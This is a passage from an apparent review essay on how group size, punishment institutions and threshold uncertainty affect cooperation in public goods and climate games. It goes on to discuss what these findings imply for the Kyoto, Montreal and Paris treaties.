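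*Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) reports an experiment with a game closer to one with a target. Contributing cost 10 points and added 5 points to every member's payoff, but only until the number of contributors reached a limit of 10 or, in another version, 20. Volunteers in Spain made one decision online every two weeks, in groups that shrank from 40 to 5 over eight sessions, and saw no results until the end. Cooperation rose steadily with group size, although the researchers had expected it to peak near the limit and then fall in larger groups. The odds that a person contributed were about 80 percent higher in groups of 40 than in groups of 5. About half of the players never contributed.

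Much of the difference from the climate game arises because contributions raise payoffs even when few people contribute. In groups of 30, about 20 percent of people contributed. At that rate, six contributors in a group of 30 add 30 points to everyone's payoff, while one contributor in a group of five adds 5. In the climate game, a group with only 20 percent contributing would fail at either size, and the money given would be wasted. The lack of feedback also matters, because players could not watch a deficit grow and give up.

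Every volunteer played in the largest group first and the smallest last, so the decline could be due to time instead of group size. Only 107 of the 200 people recruited made every decision. Pereda and colleagues found that those who dropped out had cooperated about as often as those who stayed, but people could still have become less generous over the four months.

A fixed target does not always produce a clear size effect either. In *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?* (Feltovich and Grossman, 2015), groups of 2 to 15 people played a threshold game once, so there was no running total to discourage them. In some sessions, the whole group received a suggestion from one randomly chosen member before playing. Li and Noussair list this study among those that found no systematic effect of size on cooperation.

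Communication may also help large groups more than the Kunming results suggest. In *Group size and common value public goods*, players decided how much to give without knowing exactly how valuable the public good was, and they could share what they knew about its value. People in larger groups were slightly less truthful, yet larger groups benefited more from communicating. In Kunming, everyone already knew the payoffs, so players could learn from messages only what the others thought and wanted.

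Players may think of their group as larger than the number of people in the laboratory. In *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues let groups of up to 60 people spend real money on buying and withdrawing European emission permits. Contributions did not decline over the rounds, although they usually do in games played for money alone. Participants took account of the others in the laboratory only in the first rounds, and the researchers suggest that participants saw themselves as part of a much larger group that included people outside. In some collective-risk games, players' contributions also went to a real climate purpose, such as the newspaper advertisement in 2008 and the trees in Barcelona. If those players thought the same way, group size could have a weaker effect there than in a game where only the players' own money is at stake.

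## Who does the punishing, and at what scale

In the Wenzhou experiment, a computer imposed the fines and the whole group shared the cost. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find the free riders, fine them and bear the cost, and people willing to contribute to the target may not want to do any of that.

### Leaving enforcement to others

Enforcement is itself a public good. If a fine makes a free rider contribute, the whole group benefits, including members who did not help pay for imposing it. A member who contributes to the target but lets others pay for the punishing is a second-order free rider. Second-order free riders do no harm while enough others are paying, but they always end up with slightly more money than the punishers. If everyone copies them, nobody is left to fine ordinary free riders.

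If a single volunteer in a group of five had paid the 1-unit cost of a fine in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the other three contributors would have benefited from the same deterrent without paying for it.

Groups can punish in two ways. In peer punishment, individuals spend their own money to fine one another after seeing what each has done. In pool punishment, members pay in advance into an institution that does the fining. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) note in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* that peer punishers pay only when there is someone to punish, so in a group without free riders nobody can tell a punisher from someone who would never punish. They contrast this with an institution, which needs money all the time. This is wasteful when everyone cooperates, but it reveals at once who has not paid.

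### When members punish one another

Peer punishment may not get weaker as a group grows. Each punisher has more people to watch and must spread the same money across more free riders, but there are also more punishers. Suppose a fifth of the members are willing to spend 2 units each on punishment, and two fifths are free riders. A group of five has one punisher and two free riders, so each free rider receives 1 unit's worth of punishment. A group of ten has two punishers and four free riders, so each free rider still receives 1 unit's worth.

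In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) simulated groups of five and ten, then ran experiments with both sizes. The simulated players were modelled on types found in earlier experiments. Some always contributed, some never did, some contributed until too many others stopped, and some punished. In the experiments, the large groups contributed no less than the small ones, because punishment did not fall appreciably with size. Contributions did fall when members could observe only part of their group. Carpenter concludes that size harms cooperation only to the extent that it limits what members know about one another.

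This fits the Wenzhou result for certain fines, where a larger group never had worse monitoring and size made almost no difference.

Peer punishment was also cheap in Carpenter's pilot experiments, where people spent an average of 3.54 francs, the laboratory's currency, to take 22.49 from their targets, or about 6.35 for each franc spent. In the version with the lower return, a player gained 0.625 units by keeping one unit instead of contributing it, and a punisher could cancel that gain by spending a tenth of a unit. In Wenzhou, spending the same amount would have removed only 0.3 units.

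A player who cared only about money would not spend even that much, since someone else might do the punishing. People in these experiments punish anyway, so many of them resist the temptation of second-order free riding, at least when punishing costs little. But Carpenter's game had no target and no threat of collective loss, and people may not punish as readily when they need the money to close a shortfall.

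### Agreeing to be bound

Setting up an institution requires its members' agreement as well as a willingness to punish, and group size affects whether they agree.

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, studied this with 308 students from Goethe University in Frankfurt. The students played online in 2020, in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12, for 20 rounds. Each had 10 points a round. Every point given to the common project became 2.4 points, which the group split equally. Each round had three stages:

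1. Players said whether they were willing to commit to giving all 10 points.
2. The volunteers learned how many there were and voted on whether to make the commitment binding. It took effect only if every volunteer voted for it.
3. If the vote passed, the volunteers gave their 10 points automatically and paid 1 point each for the institution. Everyone else gave whatever they liked. If it failed, all players were free to choose.

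There were no fines, but the researchers treat a binding commitment as equivalent to a sanctioning institution strong enough to make its members comply.

With this split, an agreement covering the same proportion of the group was worth the same to its members at every group size. If half the players joined and nobody else gave anything, each member earned 11 points, one more than with no agreement and no contributions. If everyone joined, each earned 23. Players interested only in money should therefore have behaved the same way in groups of every size.

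They did not.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds in which a binding agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposals in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Proposals covering everyone that passed | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Proposals covering at least three quarters, but not everyone, that passed | 44% | 11% | 13% |
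| Average contribution out of 10 | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |

The difference between groups of 4 and the two larger sizes is statistically significant, but the difference between 8 and 12 is not. Most of the drop occurred between 4 and 8 members, and it persisted as players gained experience. In the last ten rounds, the rates were 43, 17 and 15 percent for groups of 4, 8 and 12.

Once an agreement was in force, group size made little difference to average contributions, which were 9.16, 9.24 and 8.65 points across the three sizes. Larger groups did worse because they rarely got an agreement into force and because they contributed less after a failed vote, 1.60 points in groups of 12 against 3.70 in groups of 4.

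### One refusal is enough

One of the two obstacles was getting everybody to volunteer. If each person has a 78 percent chance of volunteering, everybody volunteers 37 percent of the time in a group of 4, 14 percent in a group of 8 and 5 percent in a group of 12. These figures are close to what happened, so the results can be explained without assuming that people in larger groups were less willing.

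The other obstacle was the vote on agreements that a few people had stayed out of. About a fifth of the players who ever faced such a vote rejected every agreement that covered most of the group but not all of it. Detemple and Kosfeld call them naysayers. At least 96 percent of the time, they voted for agreements that included everyone, so they objected to others free riding, not to commitments as such.

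In a group of 12 with 11 volunteers, each member of the agreement would earn 21 points and the outsider 32, if the outsider gave nothing. A naysayer could bring everyone's earnings down to about 10 by voting no, giving up roughly 11 points to stop the outsider from earning 32.

The unanimity rule gave every naysayer a veto, and the chance that a group contains at least one naysayer grows quickly with its size. If each member independently has a one-in-five chance of being a naysayer, the probability that a group of N members contains at least one is 1 − 0.8^N.

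| Group size (N) | Predicted share of groups with a naysayer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 42% |
| 8 | 83% | 77% |
| 12 | 93% | 90% |

The prediction is good for the larger groups and too high for groups of 4, but the observed 42 percent there comes from only 5 groups out of 12. If the true rate were 59 percent, 5 or fewer would occur about 18 percent of the time. The observed shares should also be a little lower than predicted, because people could reveal themselves as naysayers only by volunteering when most of the others did. Larger groups had more chances to include a naysayer, though the proportion of naysayers did not rise with size. The curve flattens between groups of 8 and 12, as does the success of the agreements.

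A veto can still be useful if it scares outsiders into joining. This worked better in small groups. After a vote on a nearly complete agreement failed, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of 4 but only 28 percent of the time in groups of 8 and 12. Detemple and Kosfeld cannot fully explain the drop. Outsiders in larger groups were more likely to underestimate how many others would volunteer, so they often saw more volunteers than they expected, but this did not persuade them to volunteer themselves.

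A majority vote would remove the veto, but Detemple and Kosfeld point out that in many collective problems nobody has the authority to bind those who disagree. Anyone who expected to be outvoted could decline to volunteer. Detemple and Kosfeld also cite an experiment with groups of ten in which letting members agree on a lower level of commitment did no better than requiring a full contribution.

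The instructions printed with the paper list a return of 0.15 points per player in groups of 12, but a multiplier of 2.4 would give 0.2. The 0.15 is probably a misprint. If it isn't, agreements were less profitable in groups of 12 than the researchers intended, but the fall between groups of 4 and groups of 8 is unaffected.

The Frankfurt game had no target and no loss probability. A naysayer might relent if a failed vote meant a 90 percent chance of losing everything. But while an agreement covering 11 of 12 players delivered eleven twelfths of the benefit in Frankfurt, it would miss the target and be worth nothing in a climate game where each member gives only a fair share. To reach the target, the members would have to give extra to cover the outsider, and a fifth of the Frankfurt players refused to accept that kind of unfairness.

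### One institution or many

If eight people struggle to agree, an institution that covers everybody looks hopeless, while one that covers a handful of people looks feasible. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares these two kinds of institution by adding punishment to the simplified climate game that Santos and Pacheco had studied without it.

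They simulated a population of 100 people who play in random groups of four, each of which needs three contributors. There are three kinds of behaviour, with all amounts measured as a share of the starting money:

- Contributors give 0.1.
- Punishers give 0.1 and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards an institution.
- Free riders give nothing, and lose 0.3 if an institution is working.

Under local enforcement, each group has its own institution, which works if at least a quarter of the group (one person in four) pays the tax. It fines only the free riders in that group. Under global enforcement, one institution covers the whole population. It works if at least 25 of the 100 people pay the tax, and it fines every free rider. People play in groups of four in both versions, so only the scale of punishment differs.

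As in Santos and Pacheco's model, people tend to copy others who earn more and occasionally switch to a random behaviour. The researchers then calculated the fraction of groups that succeed in the long run.

| Loss probability (r) | Groups that succeed with one global institution | Groups that succeed with local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The scale of the punishing institution almost entirely determines the outcome at the lower loss probability but hardly matters at the higher one. The global institution was at best slightly better than no institution.

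### Why the loss probability matters so much

The difference between the two rows comes from a player's chance of being pivotal, which is at most 0.444 in a group of four that needs three contributors. At a loss probability of 0.2, a contribution is therefore worth at most 0.089 (0.444 × 0.2), which is less than its cost of 0.1. Without fines, contributing is never worthwhile, however common it is. At a loss probability of 0.5, a contribution can be worth 0.22, more than twice its cost, and the risk of loss provides most of the incentive that a fine would otherwise have to provide.

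At 0.2, though, the shortfall is small, so a few punishers can make a large difference if their institutions are local. When two thirds of the population contribute, two punishers among the 100 people are enough to make contributing the better choice, because a free rider has about a 6 percent chance of meeting one of them. With 13 punishers, that chance passes one in three, and contributing beats free riding even if nobody else contributes. One in three is also the break-even risk in Wenzhou for players who are not pivotal, since the fine in both cases is three times the cost of contributing. Under the global institution, even 24 punishers achieve nothing.

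Under local institutions, the risk of being punished rises gradually with the number of punishers. A single institution instead raises the risk from 0 to 1 all at once, when the number of punishers reaches a threshold that a population of free riders will hardly ever reach by chance.

### How the single institution collapses

The global institution fails even after passing the threshold. If 30 of the 100 people become punishers, each free rider loses 0.3 while each punisher pays 0.13 in total, so free riders start to copy the others. In the simulation, a free rider who compares payoffs with a punisher switches about 70 percent of the time, and free riding soon almost disappears.

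A punisher always earns exactly 0.03 less than a contributor in the same position. When the two meet, the punisher stops paying the tax 54 percent of the time, and the contributor starts paying it 46 percent of the time, so the number of punishers slowly falls. The harm goes unnoticed because there are hardly any free riders left to punish. Once there are fewer than 25 punishers, the institution closes and free riders again earn 0.1 more than contributors. The population then returns to free riding and stays there most of the time.

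A global institution that punishes free riders loses its funding once it has eliminated them, because it no longer seems necessary. Its funding falls through second-order free riding, in which people contribute to the public good but not to the institution that punishes those who don't. This looks harmless when there are no ordinary free riders left to punish.

Punishers in local institutions also earn 0.03 less than contributors, and Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that neither local nor global institutions are robust to free riding. When a local punisher gives up, though, only the groups that person would have been in lose protection. Random changes in behaviour also keep supplying new punishers, each of whom is useful immediately. Both arrangements did better in the simulations when people changed their behaviour more often.

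Group size matters for the same reason. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people are punishers and that a quarter of each group must pay for its institution to work. About 60 percent of groups of four then have a working institution, compared with 50 percent of groups of eight and 36 percent of groups of 20. If the group is the entire population, it has no working institution. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local institutions kept a significant advantage across a wide range of group sizes. In a later review, Pacheco and colleagues predict that the advantage will hold for all group sizes, but it must shrink to nothing as the group approaches the whole population.

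The order also reverses when punishers are common. With 30 punishers, a global institution reaches everyone, while about a quarter of groups of four have no punisher to protect them. Large-scale enforcement is therefore better when willing punishers are plentiful and can be relied on to stay, and small-scale enforcement is better when they are scarce.

### Fining people who don't pay for the fines

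The collapse also depends on the modellers' choice to let contributors skip the tax without penalty. Ishikawa and Fontanari studied what happens when the institution also fines contributors who skip it. Their game has no target or loss probability, but like the 2013 model, it has contributors, free riders, punishers and an institution that needs a minimum number of payers.

They found that a population of only punishers can sustain itself if the fine for not funding the institution exceeds each punisher's share of the running costs, and the fine for free riding exceeds that share plus the cost of contributing. These conditions are easier to meet if the punishers split the costs, so that each pays less as their number grows.

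With the amounts from Vasconcelos and colleagues, the second fine, for skipping the tax, could be tiny. If a quarter of the members paying 0.03 each is enough to run the institution, each member owes only 0.0075 when everyone pays. Any fine above 0.0075, which is a fortieth of the fine for free riding, would keep them paying.

In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, a population of free riders is always stable, and the institution cannot fine anyone until there are enough punishers. So a large institution that compels its members to fund it can last once it exists, but it is unlikely to arise through chance and imitation. The Wenzhou experiment avoided this problem because its rules already included a compulsory charge.

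### How much a fine costs to impose

Local institutions also succeed at low risk in large part because their fines cost little to impose. In a group with one punisher and three free riders, a tax of 0.03 takes 0.9 from the free riders. The table compares this with other assumptions about what enforcement can achieve.

| Source | What offenders lose for each unit spent on enforcement |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, computer fines | 3 |
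| Carpenter, peer punishment | 6.35 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, local institutions | 3 to 30, depending on the mix of members |

The high end is implausible for anything that involves inspection, and it arises in groups with many free riders and a single punisher, where local institutions need it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a higher tax eventually drives punishers out, so local institutions may lose part of their advantage when enforcement costs more.

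The model's low-risk case is closer to the laboratory experiment than it looks. A contribution in the model costs a tenth of a player's money, so at a loss probability of 0.2 the expected loss is twice the cost. In Wenzhou, the expected loss only equalled the cost at a loss probability of 0.5. By that measure, the Wenzhou students had less reason to fear failure than the simulated players at 0.2, which may partly explain why they needed so much punishment.

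### Rewards first, then fines

An institution could pay contributors instead of fining free riders. Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, compared the two using groups of ten in a population of 50. The institution had a fixed budget for each group, which it either shared equally among the contributors or spent on fining the free riders equally. Each unit spent raised or lowered payoffs by one unit.

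Rewards worked better when the loss probability was low, and fines worked slightly better when it was high, because the institution divides its budget among the players it rewards or fines. With a budget of 0.25 and a contribution cost of 0.1, a single contributor in a group of ten receives the whole 0.25, well above the cost of contributing. If the institution spent the same budget on fines, each of the nine free riders would lose less than 0.03, too little to make them change. With nine contributors and one free rider, a reward is worth less than 0.03 to each contributor, while a fine takes 0.25 from the free rider.

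Rewards therefore get cooperation started, and fines keep it going. The best policy in the model was to reward contributors until half the population were contributing and then switch entirely to fines. If the institution could not tell how many were contributing, switching too late did less harm than switching too early, except when the loss probability was high.

Fines fail to start cooperation here because the budget is fixed and many free riders share the penalty. The earlier calculation for the climate game, in which a fine above the break-even risk removes the barrier altogether, assumed that each free rider faces the same fine no matter how many there are. That was true in Wenzhou, where the total cost of punishment rose with the number of free riders. A real enforcement agency probably falls between a fixed budget and a constant fine per free rider, because it can pursue only a limited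 number of cases at once.

Góis and colleagues take the institution and its budget for granted, so nobody can free ride on paying for it.

### Letting the payers vote

*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces the funding problem. Groups of eight need six contributors to succeed. Besides contributors and free riders, there are punishers and rewarders, who each pay a tax of 0.03 to a local institution. If at least two members pay, the institution doubles the money and the majority of payers decides how to use it. Punishers vote to take that amount from the free riders, and rewarders vote to share it among everyone who contributed. A tie splits the money between the two uses.

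The researchers compared four arrangements by the loss probability at which about half of the groups succeed. A lower probability is better because it means people cooperate even when the risk is smaller.

| Arrangement | Loss probability needed for half the groups to succeed |
|---|---|
| No institution | 0.755 |
| Local institutions that only punish | 0.695 |
| Local institutions that only reward | 0.675 |
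| Local institutions whose payers vote | 0.640 |

The elected institutions do better because they let a population escape widespread free riding through a rise in either rewarders or punishers. Institutions limited to one tool offer only one of these routes. In the simulations, rewarders drove about five times as many escapes as punishers did.

The gains are modest, since even the best arrangement needs a loss probability well above one half. In a version of the model with 70 people, the population stayed close to universal free riding below that level. By contrast, under the local institutions in the 2013 model, more than half of the groups succeeded at a loss probability of 0.2. The price of punishment is a likely cause. Two payers in a group of eight raise 0.06, which the institution turns into 0.12. If the other six free ride, each loses 0.02, a fifth of what they saved by not contributing.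 In the 2013 model, each would have lost 0.3.

Second-order free riding also remains common. At a loss probability of 0.8, the 70-person version settled at 52 contributors, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 free riders. Only one in five of those who contributed to the target also paid for the institution, and the rest shared in the reward when rewarders won the vote.

### Small groups by assumption

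All three simulations place people in groups of 4, 8 or 10 before any institution appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues justify this by citing the earlier finding that cooperation suffers if the whole population forms one group. They therefore found that small institutions are better at policing small groups. They did not test whether people who share a single large target should split their enforcement into small units.

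Each simulated group also has its own target and its own disaster. If three of four members contribute, that group is safe even if every other group fails, so the benefits of a local institution stay with the people who fund it. Because the real atmosphere is shared, a well-policed group would still face the danger created by the others and would therefore gain less from policing its members.

The simulated institutions are also much easier to set up than the real ones in Frankfurt. One willing punisher in four is enough, nobody can veto the punisher, and free riders have to accept the fines. The Frankfurt players needed every volunteer's consent and could not punish anyone who stayed out. Even in groups of four, the size at which the 2013 simulations look best, they reached a binding agreement in fewer than four in ten rounds.

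## What this implies for international agreements

Jiang and colleagues end their 2016 paper by advising climate negotiators, "with all due caution", that countries should impose economic sanctions on those that don't cooperate and that fewer countries should negotiate each treaty. They add that a sanction has to look almost certain to work, and that researchers should repeat the game with people from different countries. The advice on sanctions follows fairly directly from the experiment, but the advice on smaller groups depends on a feature of the experiment that is absent from real negotiations.

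### One climate

In Wenzhou, as in the simulations of local institutions, each group had its own target and its own disaster, but countries share one atmosphere. If 12 countries split into four groups of three, every country remains in danger until all four groups meet their targets.

At the Kunming success rates without messages, four groups of three that each succeeded 55 percent of the time would all succeed only about 9 percent of the time, no better than the 12 percent for a single group of 11. With messages, all four would succeed at least 65 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for a group of 11. Splitting up can therefore still help, but only if the small groups hardly ever fail.

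Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people try just as hard when their own group's success is not enough. At a 55 percent success rate, the other three groups would all succeed only 17 percent of the time, so a group that met its own target would usually have paid for nothing, like an individual who contributes to a group that fails.

Small groups make more sense when their members cause most of the problem. China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Indonesia produce about 60 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among those six could achieve a lot and might also bring in others. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, point out that some countries have used two-party deals to encourage less motivated ones, and that many people saw a joint announcement by the United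 States and China this way.

Countries also differ far more in wealth than the Wenzhou students, who all began with the same 20 units. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the software made three players in each group of six give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. This left the second three richer, but they still gave much less than the poor players once everyone could choose. Groups avoided the disaster far more often if players could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means. Negotiators can talk, unlike the Wenzhou students, so the Wenzhou experiment may overstate how much punishment a large group of countries needs.

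### When nobody knows the target

The Wenzhou players knew exactly how much their group had to collect, whereas climate scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the boundary for preserving the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about the threshold for disaster and the damage it would do affects cooperation. Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how much damage it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

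Barrett and Dannenberg ran a second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that varied how uncertain the threshold was. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, and if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The players exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges, then bought chips once. With a threshold of 150 chips, the fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6.

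The middle column of the table, calculated from these rules, shows what one more chip is worth to its buyer when the group's total is within the uncertain range. The success rates come from Hurlstone and colleagues' account of the experiment.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
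| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

Buying an expensive chip, which costs €1, is worthwhile only if the range of possible targets is narrower than about 16 chips. The results change at the same point. Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect, because the chip that completes a known target still prevents the whole loss, whatever its size.

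Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether reducing uncertainty about the threshold partway through the game could restore cooperation. They put 240 people in Australia into groups of six and used the rules of the 2008 game, except that in most groups the threshold could be any amount from $0 to $240. In the sixth of ten rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Learning the narrower range increased cooperation and made the disaster less likely, though not reliably, while learning the wider range did neither.

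This is roughly what we would expect from the payoffs. If six players interested only in money chose once and gave equal amounts, the most they could sustain in total would be about $11 with the full range, $99 with the wide warning and $125 with the narrow one. At $125, the group would still have about a 31 percent chance of falling short.

Real uncertainty may be worse. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did especially badly when players did not even know the probabilities. In *Evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma*, Tavoni (2014) applies this point to the idea that cooperation could start in small groups and spread. Tavoni finds the idea promising when people think the risk is high, but "hostage" to uncertainty about the threshold.

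When the threshold is uncertain, as when the group is very large, a penalty has to provide nearly all the incentive to contribute. This strengthens the case for sanctions and weakens the case for small groups, which lose their advantage if their members don't know the threshold.

### How many countries join

Unlike the students in the experiments, governments can leave an agreement or refuse to be fined. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, has argued since the 1990s that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

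Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 1 unit and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A country that cuts alone loses 0.7, but four countries that cut together each gain 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting, because they would each lose 0.1 by continuing. All four are therefore pivotal, and the treaty holds. If a fifth country joins, no member is pivotal, because the other four would carry on without it. Each of the five gains 0.5 but could gain 1.2 by leaving.

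In this model, the stable treaty has four members whether the world has ten countries or 200. If all 200 countries cut emissions, each would gain 59. The treaty stays small because countries free ride, and it does not solve that problem. Tavoni describes a similar result in the wider literature, where a handful of countries agree to modest cuts.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for only 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. The Montreal Protocol, which controls the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has both near-universal membership and binding cuts, so it most needs explaining. The table compares the three treaties as first negotiated.

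| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to enter into force | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of 1986 consumption | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of global emissions |
| If a member misses its commitment | Left for the members to decide later | Shortfall plus 30% comes off its next allowance | A committee offers help |
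| If a country stays out | Members ban trade with it in the controlled chemicals | Nothing | Nothing |
| Leaving | After four years, with a year's notice | After three years, with a year's notice | After three years, with a year's notice |

### Minimum participation

A treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it makes some countries' decisions pivotal. It also replaces an unknown threshold in the climate with a known one in the treaty text, which the threshold experiments suggest should help.

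The Kyoto Protocol shows that a country whose participation is essential can ask for something in return. The treaty could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 percent, so its withdrawal in 2001 left the others with 64 percent. Russia had produced 17 percent, so the treaty could not take effect without it. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after agreeing terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization.

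The Montreal Protocol's condition was tighter on emissions but required fewer countries. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if 11 ratifications covered two thirds of consumption by then. There were 30 by that date, 14 of them from the previous 16 days. Eleven of those 14 came from the European Economic Community and its members, which had agreed to act together, so European coordination probably explains the rush as much as the clause does.

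A minimum participation rule gives countries an incentive to join only until the treaty takes effect. After that, the countries that have not joined are no longer needed, and those that have joined may not be needed either. Members therefore need some other incentive to stay.

### How certain the penalty is, and how large

Kyoto's penalty was milder than it looks. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to give up 130 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. Because the midpoints of the two periods were five years apart, the extra 30 percent was equivalent to borrowing emissions at an interest rate of about 5.4 percent a year. By contrast, the fine in Wenzhou was three times what a free rider saved.

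Kyoto's penalty was also very unlikely to hurt any country. A country could avoid it by not accepting a limit for the next period, or by negotiating a looser one. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences of breaking the rules, and the members set up the penalty without one. Governments that thought they would never face the penalty were probably right, whereas the students in Wenzhou may have underestimated their risk of a fine.

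Montreal's penalty for outsiders, by contrast, is automatic. The 1987 text required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start, and did not let members decide case by case. The only exception is for a non-member that has shown it meets the limits anyway, so the penalty depends on behaviour, as the fine in Wenzhou did. *Article 4*, the current text kept by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), extends the bans to several more groups of chemicals and covers exports as well as imports.

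The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only that the parties approve, at their first meeting, a procedure for dealing with members that broke the rules. The procedure they adopted relies mostly on technical and financial help and formal cautions, with the suspension of treaty rights held in reserve.

### Who enforces, and who can leave

The Paris Agreement contains no punishments. Article 15 sets up a committee of experts that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can ask a country to explain itself and help it draw up a plan. In the climate game's terms, the punishment risk p is zero, and countries contribute because of reputation, domestic politics or self-interest. Hurlstone and colleagues note that when players in threshold experiments do not know the target, they propose more than they pledge and pledge more than they give. The researchers see a parallel in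 what countries have promised under Paris.

The Kyoto Protocol had a committee with a separate enforcement branch, but the offender had to cooperate in its own punishment. Under the Montreal Protocol, each member's customs officers enforce the rules. This resembles the local institutions that did well in simulations, and members don't have to fund or vote on a central enforcer each time a country breaks the rules.

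Members can leave an agreement to avoid a penalty, so a penalty cannot hurt them more than leaving would. Canada had promised under Kyoto to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 its government announced its withdrawal, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended, and Canada never faced the penalty. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

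A country may also leave the Montreal Protocol, and its right to do so is almost the same as in Kyoto. UNEP's *Article 19* allows any member to withdraw with a year's notice after four years of obligations. But the trade bans on non-members then apply to that country, so the consequences of leaving are quite different from those in Kyoto.

### Why harsher enforcement can lose members

Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that compliance and participation are one problem. A fine for breaking a treaty applies only to countries that have joined it, so a heavier fine makes governments more careful about joining.

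In the four-country example, each member gains 0.2 from the treaty. Suppose members that miss the target are certain to be fined 3 units, three times the cost of cutting, as in Wenzhou. A government that thinks it has more than a 7 percent chance of falling short despite paying for the cuts would expect to lose more in fines than it gains from membership. It would stay out, though it would have joined without the fine, and the treaty would collapse. Negotiators can keep everyone in by asking for so little that no fine is needed, so a treaty with perfect compliance may have achieved very little.

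The laboratory experiments with fines fix participation at 100 percent, so they measure compliance but not whether players would join. The Frankfurt game comes closer to the real problem because players could refuse to be bound, and its larger groups rarely brought an agreement into force.

Barrett's own reply is that a penalty can secure both if it falls on countries outside the treaty. Suppose each non-member loses trade worth 2 units if every other country is a member, and proportionally less if fewer are. If joining costs a net 0.7 units, countries prefer to join once more than 35 percent of the others are members, and to stay out below that share. Minimum participation then has a second purpose, because a treaty that takes effect only above this tipping point can grow without further persuasion. The share needed does not depend on the number of countries. If trade is concentrated in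 a few large economies, those few may be enough.

Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat, even though cutting off trade hurts them too. They will be more willing if trade with free riders harms them, for example because factories move to countries without emissions limits. A ban on imports then protects members' own industries, so enforcing it is not a sacrifice.

The Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has joined, is the best evidence that the threat of trade bans can work, but several other things also helped. Substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable. The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years, and richer members later set up a fund to pay for those cuts. The bans were rarely used because almost every country joined, which could mean either that the threat worked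 or that it was not needed.

The ozone treaty required its members to consider banning products made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A climate treaty with trade measures would have to cover products made with fossil energy but not containing it, because almost all products are of this kind.

### Climate clubs and the European border levy

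In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around the difficulty. Countries in the club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff would be uniform, members would not need to calculate the carbon emitted in making each product.

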